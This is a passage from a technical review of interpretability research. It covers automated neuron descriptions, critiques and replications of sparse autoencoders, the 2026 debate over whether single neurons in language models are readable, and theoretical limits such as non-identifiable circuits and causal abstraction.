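OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) automated the whole procedure. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It then used the description alone to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of test passages. A description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each accounted for most of what its neuron does when most active.

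Each score came from ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. This makes the test too easy, as an invented example shows. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and a collection of 100,000 sentences divides up as follows.

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence names a day | 400 | 400 |
| Sentence names no day | 600 | 98,600 |

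If the neuron responds most strongly to "Wednesday", the five top sentences all name a day, as predicted. The description is right about 99 per cent of all sentences, so it will also be right about all five random ones with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95 per cent. It will probably get ten out of ten. Yet the description raises many false alarms, because half of the sentences that name a day leave the neuron silent. It also misses most of what the neuron does:

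$$\text{precision} = \frac{400}{400+400} = 0.5 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{400}{400+600} = 0.4$$

Precision is the share of predicted activations that happen, and recall is the share of actual activations that the description predicts.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's neuron descriptions, chosen at random from those scoring at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, where text fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences using words and phrases that fitted each description. To look for misses, where text activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description, they searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the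 week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday". Among these high-scoring descriptions, a higher score from OpenAI's method did not go with better results in the retest (a correlation of −0.1).

Part of the shortfall comes from a stricter standard. Huang's team counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim concerned the neuron's strongest activations. A description can be right about those and wrong about all the weaker ones, which limits its value to someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector.

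Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the network answer 2001. They made such swaps with groups of neurons that had related descriptions, using tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons picked by description had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, though numbers were a partial exception. Neurons picked by measuring how closely their activity followed the relevant words had much more effect, so the network did contain the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

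OpenAI had anticipated much of this. It listed as limitations that high-scoring descriptions might fail on other kinds of text, and that the method covered only what activates a neuron and not what the neuron does next. Two of its researchers discussed the evaluation with Huang's team. Three of the team's five members had helped create distributed alignment search, which looks for concepts spread across many neurons, and their paper ends by recommending explanations of how groups of neurons work together. Their involvement in that method does not affect the precision and recall figures, but it is a reason to judge the recommendation separately.

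### Coffee, coffins and five kinds of coffee feature

SAEs were meant to avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported using an SAE to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot. The best-known feature they found responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They reported that many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, and that amplifying a feature could steer what the model wrote.

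These reports support three claims of different strength: that the features exist, meaning that the SAE's dictionary reflects something the network learned; that the labels are right; and that the features are useful. Critics have sometimes undermined one of these claims and written as if they had undermined all three.

*EIS XIII* (2024), an early critique concerned with usefulness, complained that Anthropic had presented "cherry-picked proofs of concept" without showing that SAEs could compete with other tools for finding faults in models. Its author had published probabilities for what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, and scored the paper against them. An achievement forecast at 90 per cent added 0.1 points if it happened and subtracted 0.9 if it didn't, so a paper that did as well as forecast would score near zero. Anthropic's 2024 paper scored −0.74. The score reflects one critic's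 expectations, though they were fixed in advance.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results. They couldn't inspect Claude, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model for which others had already trained an SAE at each of the 32 layers and labelled the features automatically. They reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. When the team amplified it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

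Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the team suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature for drinks did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on 97 per cent of tokens.

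Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that should fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Steering was also erratic. When they amplified a tennis feature slightly, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only when they doubled the amplification.

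The "coff" feature is mislabeled, but it doesn't undermine the claim that features exist. It responds to a definite pattern, and suppressing it affects that same pattern. Anthropic did not train these SAEs or write these labels, and its researchers had said in 2023 that they did not think their own features were completely free of mixed meanings. Ronge's team chose its examples by hand from about a million features and gives no failure rate. The team argues that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to rely on the method where safety is at stake. That is a reasonable objection to trusting labels unchecked, but hand-picked examples are weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

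### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE's features reflect what a network learned, they should look worse when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

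In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test can still give low scores. As a control, the team fed the trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. In a network with random weights, by contrast, "small" starts from the same vector every time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find a "small" feature. A feature can therefore score well just by picking out a word that was already in the input.

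Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, features in all layers mostly responded to one or a few words. For example, the trained network had a feature for economic development, while a feature from a random network responded to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen".

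Anthropic's 2023 team had run a similar control on its one-layer network, and the scores did distinguish the trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. Heap's paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of SAEs. The later title criticizes the metrics instead, and the experiment supports that criticism. It shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned, but not that the SAE has failed to find it.

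A control from 2026 randomises the SAE instead of the network. For each activation $x$, an SAE finds an approximation

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is how active that feature is. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while preventing part of each one from learning. In one version the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the rule that decides when each feature is active did. A milder version let the directions move, but only a limited distance from where they began.

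These handicapped SAEs did about as well as fully trained SAEs on the field's usual tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. Their accuracy at detecting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature was 0.69, against 0.72. On a test that edits one fact about a city while leaving others alone, they scored 0.73, against 0.72.

The closest matches mostly came from the mild version, however, and its directions are less random than they sound. The team required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value $r$. A direction can meet that limit and still move a long way towards a useful direction $f$ at right angles to $r$:

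$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

Its similarity to $f$ is then 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so this SAE may have learned a great deal. When the directions could not move, the SAE did much worse than a trained SAE on editing (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74) and on reconstructing activations (0.58 against 0.85), but it still matched the trained SAE on detecting concepts, at 0.70. That match is the most damaging result. The team's plausible explanation is that, with 73,728 features, some will line up with almost any concept by luck.

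Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an SAE recovered. Three of four popular SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the fourth found 99.9 per cent, while one of the others found three features out of 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, but how many of the right ones it finds depends on its design and the data. The team calls its results a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs".

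### Comparisons with simpler methods

A feature with a doubtful label could still be useful for a practical task, but by early 2025 few people had checked this carefully. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), lists only a few cases where SAEs had helped, each a single example, and one earlier paper reporting that they had not.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs as a way to build probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept off a network's activations. An ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, while an SAE probe uses the activity of a few features. The team chose settings in which concepts are hard to detect, expecting a short list of meaningful features to help there. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of standard methods brought no consistent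 improvement. SAEs also looked good at exposing flaws in datasets, until the team got similar results without them. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, still described more ambitious versions of the method as reasonable to pursue.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a harsher conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the test examples. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar new examples, but it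 was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

SAEs did help in one way, by showing the team that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets, and that a probe could exploit this. The team removed the differences before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues note that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the wrong cue. The team also cited disappointing results from other groups on making models forget information and on steering, the latter from AxBench, a benchmark published that year. It decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but to keep using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour.

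This refutation came from a team with a large stake in the method. The team had trained and released a widely used collection of SAEs, and two of its members also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Three of the four people who wrote the random-network study had also designed SAEs, as had Korznikov's group. Of the teams that retested SAE features experimentally, only Ronge's came from outside SAE development.

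Researchers who used SAEs in their own work were better at refuting claims about them in at least one respect. When the DeepMind team's first SAE probes disappointed, the team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little real conversation. It trained them further on chat data, which closed about half of the performance gap. An outsider testing only the published SAEs would have reported a failure about twice as large and blamed it all on the method. Users also had a practical reason to want the true answer, since they were deciding what to work on next.

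Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAE features to remove a gender cue from an occupation classifier, objected to the result. He argued that even an SAE that split activations into understandable features with nothing missing might not produce probes that generalise better to unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. Another reader added that "harmful" is a human category, and that if the model's own category is slightly different, an SAE that captured it faithfully would do worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

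A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many results and not on this one, and that a narrow loss to linear probes would have been acceptable, but the gap was wide. The objection also does not cover another finding. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on how many features the probes could use. These probes did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information that a perfect SAE would have kept.

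The two sides ended up fairly close. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be much less hopeful, but had treated SAEs as a kind of clustering that only loosely tracks the model's workings. Marks also volunteered that a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the text, worked well too, which counted against the earlier success with the occupation classifier.

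## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers developed SAEs because they had come to believe that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. Anthropic (2023), introducing its first SAE results, wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mistaken and that its best-known examples were misreadings. Cammarata presented this as a working hypothesis. Within six weeks, Goodfire had published experiments to support it, and people outside the company had published their own.

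### A cat, a car and some dogs

The disputed examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One is neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues published this circuit in *Zoom In* (2020) and used it to introduce the idea of superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature among neurons that had other uses, so that later neurons could recover it.

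Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing was stored there. The circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*. Cammarata never saw another and knows of none published since.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone described the new analysis in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. To see what a neuron detects, researchers often have an algorithm generate the image that activates it most. InceptionV1's training images contained far more dogs than cars, and the algorithm tended to drift towards dogs whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team traced the circuit again with ablations and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front, and that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats also activate 4e:55, while balls and wheels suppress it.

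With hindsight, a person can find something in common between almost any two things, so "V shape" could be a rationalisation. In its favour, it predicts responses to objects that are neither cats nor cars, and the team reports finding them. The same worry applies more strongly to "recursive generalization", the essay's general account of odd-looking neurons, in which a neuron grows new responses out of existing ones. A neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, according to Leiphone, got from rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A chain that long could connect almost any two things. Recursive generalization is testable, though, because it also predicts that each response should appear in training after the one it grew from. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way.

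Two further experiments test more directly whether a shortage of neurons makes networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to Leiphone, the ten neurons covered broader categories rather than becoming jumbled, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The team also modernised the network's architecture without changing its size or training data. Afterwards, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained.

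These are good experiments for the purpose, but Cammarata's team also decided which neurons counted as interpretable. The outside studies that followed all concern language models, so the case against the 2020 circuit rests on one team's analysis. But it is somewhat more credible because one of the circuit's proposers is making it.

### What counts as one job

For language models, the essay's headline estimate concerns "poles". In most recent models a neuron computes its activation $a$ by multiplying two numbers, and then adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream in proportion:

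$$a = \operatorname{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$ and $u$ are learned weights. The SiLU function is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the neuron adds a positive multiple of $w$ or $-w$, depending on the sign of the second factor. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles can serve different purposes.

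Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole, and many of those have a different job at each pole.

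The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its activation reaches 10 on passages about the *Titanic*, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. With a cutoff at half the maximum, the neuron has one topic. At 30 per cent it has two, and at 10 per cent it has three, unless the person counting treats ships and steam engines as one topic. Cammarata makes these points in a footnote, adding that in small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He also writes there that the score was once removed, and that early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number.

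OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the model and the definition of success also changed.

### Goodfire's evidence

Whether it is fair to ignore weak activations depends on whether the network uses them. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), began by examining this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero.

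The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent, so the weak activations have a small effect on its predictions. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, this increase means that the probability it gives the correct token falls by about 6 per cent on (geometric) average.

Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", according to which earlier components drove them and which later ones used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The older literature defined polysemanticity by what activates a neuron, whereas Tigges and colleagues treat the resemblance between those inputs as secondary to what the neuron does in the circuit.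 A neuron could therefore be polysemantic by the older definition and still have only one mode.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be recovered.
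- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these, because random text is easy to tell apart from almost any topic. Huang and colleagues showed that OpenAI's earlier scores had the same weakness. The simulation is harder to pass, because it tests whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that the rest of the network depends on. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron shows that the description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not whether it leaves other things out.

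None of these scores shows that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Bolukbasi's team had found patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in single neurons. Goodfire's paper includes the relevant control, a set of random-direction baselines, in its analysis of modes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defended neurons with experiments before Goodfire did. Their January paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. This work preceded the essay and was independent of it.

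### A smaller share of a larger number

Goodfire's figure of 2.9 per cent came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models, made up of six sizes of mixture-of-experts model and 17 dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The group reversed Goodfire's procedure by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within that limit.

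In every dense family the share falls as models grow, but the number rises. Google's Gemma 3 models show how both can happen:

| | Smallest (270 million parameters) | Largest (27 billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 1,330,000 | 36 times as many |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | down by 43% |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | 20 times as many |

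The number needed is the share multiplied by the total. The total grew 36-fold and the share fell by less than half, so the number grew about 20-fold. It grew less in other families, from 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

The number of neurons matters to someone who wants to trace everything behind one prediction, because they have to deal with 286,000 of them, however clear each one is. The share matters more for Cammarata's estimate, because it indicates how much activity a person can ignore when counting a neuron's jobs. The dense models look less favourable than Goodfire's on this measure. Even the largest Gemma 3 needs over a fifth of its neurons on each token, although the share falls as models get larger, which favours Goodfire.

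Goodfire's own figure of 7.8 per cent also looks less striking once the model's shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with its neurons included, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons. (This implies a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons per layer, since 820 out of 4,600 is about 18 per cent.) When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent.

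The group's subtler objection is that expert neurons will look selective if the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, because they then receive only a narrow range of input. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

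The post's title claims more than its experiments show. The experiments measure how many neurons a model needs, but a model could need many neurons that are all easy to read. The group says a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate will come next.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a fellow in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic look at what neurons contribute, rather than what activates them, which is what made the cat-and-car neuron famous. They give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for prompts about password cracking and for prompts about the evangelist John. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, since one password-cracking program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates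 did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

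This supports Goodfire's broader claim with a different model and method. It does not confirm the 90 per cent figure, because the 1 per cent is a share of cases, not of poles. The 1 per cent also covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron that served one purpose in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents would not add to it.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods.

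### Objections without experiments

Other critics argued about what the claim would mean if it were true. MIT Technology Review collected several reactions in October, before Goodfire's technical paper appeared, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

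Potts's objection to the essay was fair because its audits were preliminary, but the November paper has since answered part of the objection. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because labelling every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata told the magazine that it is still unclear how much combinations matter, and that some readers had taken the claims too far.

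Combinations are likely to be difficult for a technical reason. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how two components that never act together can appear strongly connected, because even perfectly clean components communicate through a stream with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. A researcher could therefore read every neuron correctly and still be wrong about how they connect.

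In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Interpretability is supposed to warn of behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the writer wanted tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The writer also suggested that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. These are only proposals, but Bolukbasi's experience with neuron 221 makes them reasonable.

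### Who stood to gain

All five people who wrote the November paper work at Goodfire, which has a large stake in the answer. OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Some critics had commitments of their own. Potts helped to create distributed alignment search, and Nanda's team had released a widely used set of SAEs, though it had since made them a lower priority.

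Shone and Dunlap's result is harder to attribute to self-interest, because Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote SAEs as the alternative to neurons. The people behind inneratom-ai are anonymous, so what they stand to gain is unknown. They did report the falling share, which partly favours Goodfire, and invited the company to point out their mistakes.

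## What theory says no test can settle

More experiments could settle much of the disagreement about single neurons. Other disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence of the usual kind researchers collected, because two explanations fit all of it. Interpretability researchers call such explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics.

### One network, two circuits

Take an invented network that computes XOR, which means that it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

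$$p = \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b) \qquad q = \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a) \qquad r = \operatorname{ReLU}(a+b) \qquad s = \operatorname{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network outputs 1 if $p + q + r - 2s$ is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise.

| $a, b$ | $p + q$ | $r - 2s$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
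| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher sets $r$ and $s$ to zero, finds that $p$ and $q$ still get every input right, and reports that the network detects "$a$ without $b$" or "$b$ without $a$". A colleague instead sets $p$ and $q$ to zero, finds that $r$ and $s$ also get every input right, and reports that the network detects "at least one, but not both". Both circuits are perfectly faithful and have two neurons, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. Testing more inputs can't either, because there are only four.

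A different kind of experiment can rule out both circuits. If someone forces $p$ to 1 while both inputs are 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit made of $r$ and $s$ still outputs 0. Forcing $r$ to 1 rules out the other circuit in the same way, leaving only an explanation that includes all four neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for an even simpler network, in which two neurons copy the input and either can switch on the output. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on which experiments are allowed. Adding experiments can eliminate perfect explanations but never create new ones. In a large language model, however, some backup pathways act only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would separate the rival explanations.

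### Counting the rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a + 2b$, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four possible inputs. The neuron can be read as "$a$ or $b$", as $b$ alone, or as "$a$ and $b$", depending on the cutoff between "off" and "on". The team accepted a reading if each gate followed correctly from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings, or more than 45,000 in total.

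Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. The standard test for this is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the output has to change as the algorithm requires. The team tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

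Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits count as rivals even if they differ by a single connection. Tiny networks trained on one easy task also have plenty of spare capacity. When the team trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of rivals fell as gates were added, up to about four. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run this kind of search on a language model, so the results show that the field's criteria can fail to single out an explanation, but not how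 often this happens.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Interchange interventions belong to the theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for interpretability, presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. A researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network and specifies how to translate that part's activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

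$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $N_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two answers agree. The paper's hand-built network has two neurons whose activations are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so the answers agree. If an experimenter replaces those two neurons' activations in this run with their activations from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, the network should output that the answers disagree.

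Philosophers had faced a similar problem decades earlier. Some proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics objected that, with enough freedom in choosing the map, almost anything would count as carrying out almost any computation. Causal abstraction is stricter because the match must also hold when someone intervenes on the system.

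Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this extra strictness is not enough. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
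- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Real networks may not satisfy all of these conditions exactly, but Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close. The mapping can succeed because the activations identify exactly which input the network received. The mapping can then work like a lookup table, arranging the activations so that every swap produces the output the algorithm would give. The theorem covers only swaps of activations that real inputs produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

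In experiments, the team matched an algorithm to networks that couldn't do the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched it on 100 per cent of interchange interventions. The team also matched it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions restores much of the test's value. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its success during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Testing on new data also showed a weakness in the flexible mapping, which failed when the sentences used names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But networks seem to store some information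 non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss it. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a mapping should be.

### Linear matches that mislead

A linear mapping can still find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proved this can happen when a layer contains two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that changes the output. If the groups are compact and far enough apart, a linear mapping can turn the difference between them into a shift along the output direction. The misleading patches that Makelov's team described are a special case.

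To demonstrate this, the team chose the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a mapping for a Pythia model under which swapping the subject's gender shifted its preference between "is" and "are", as if the model followed the rule.

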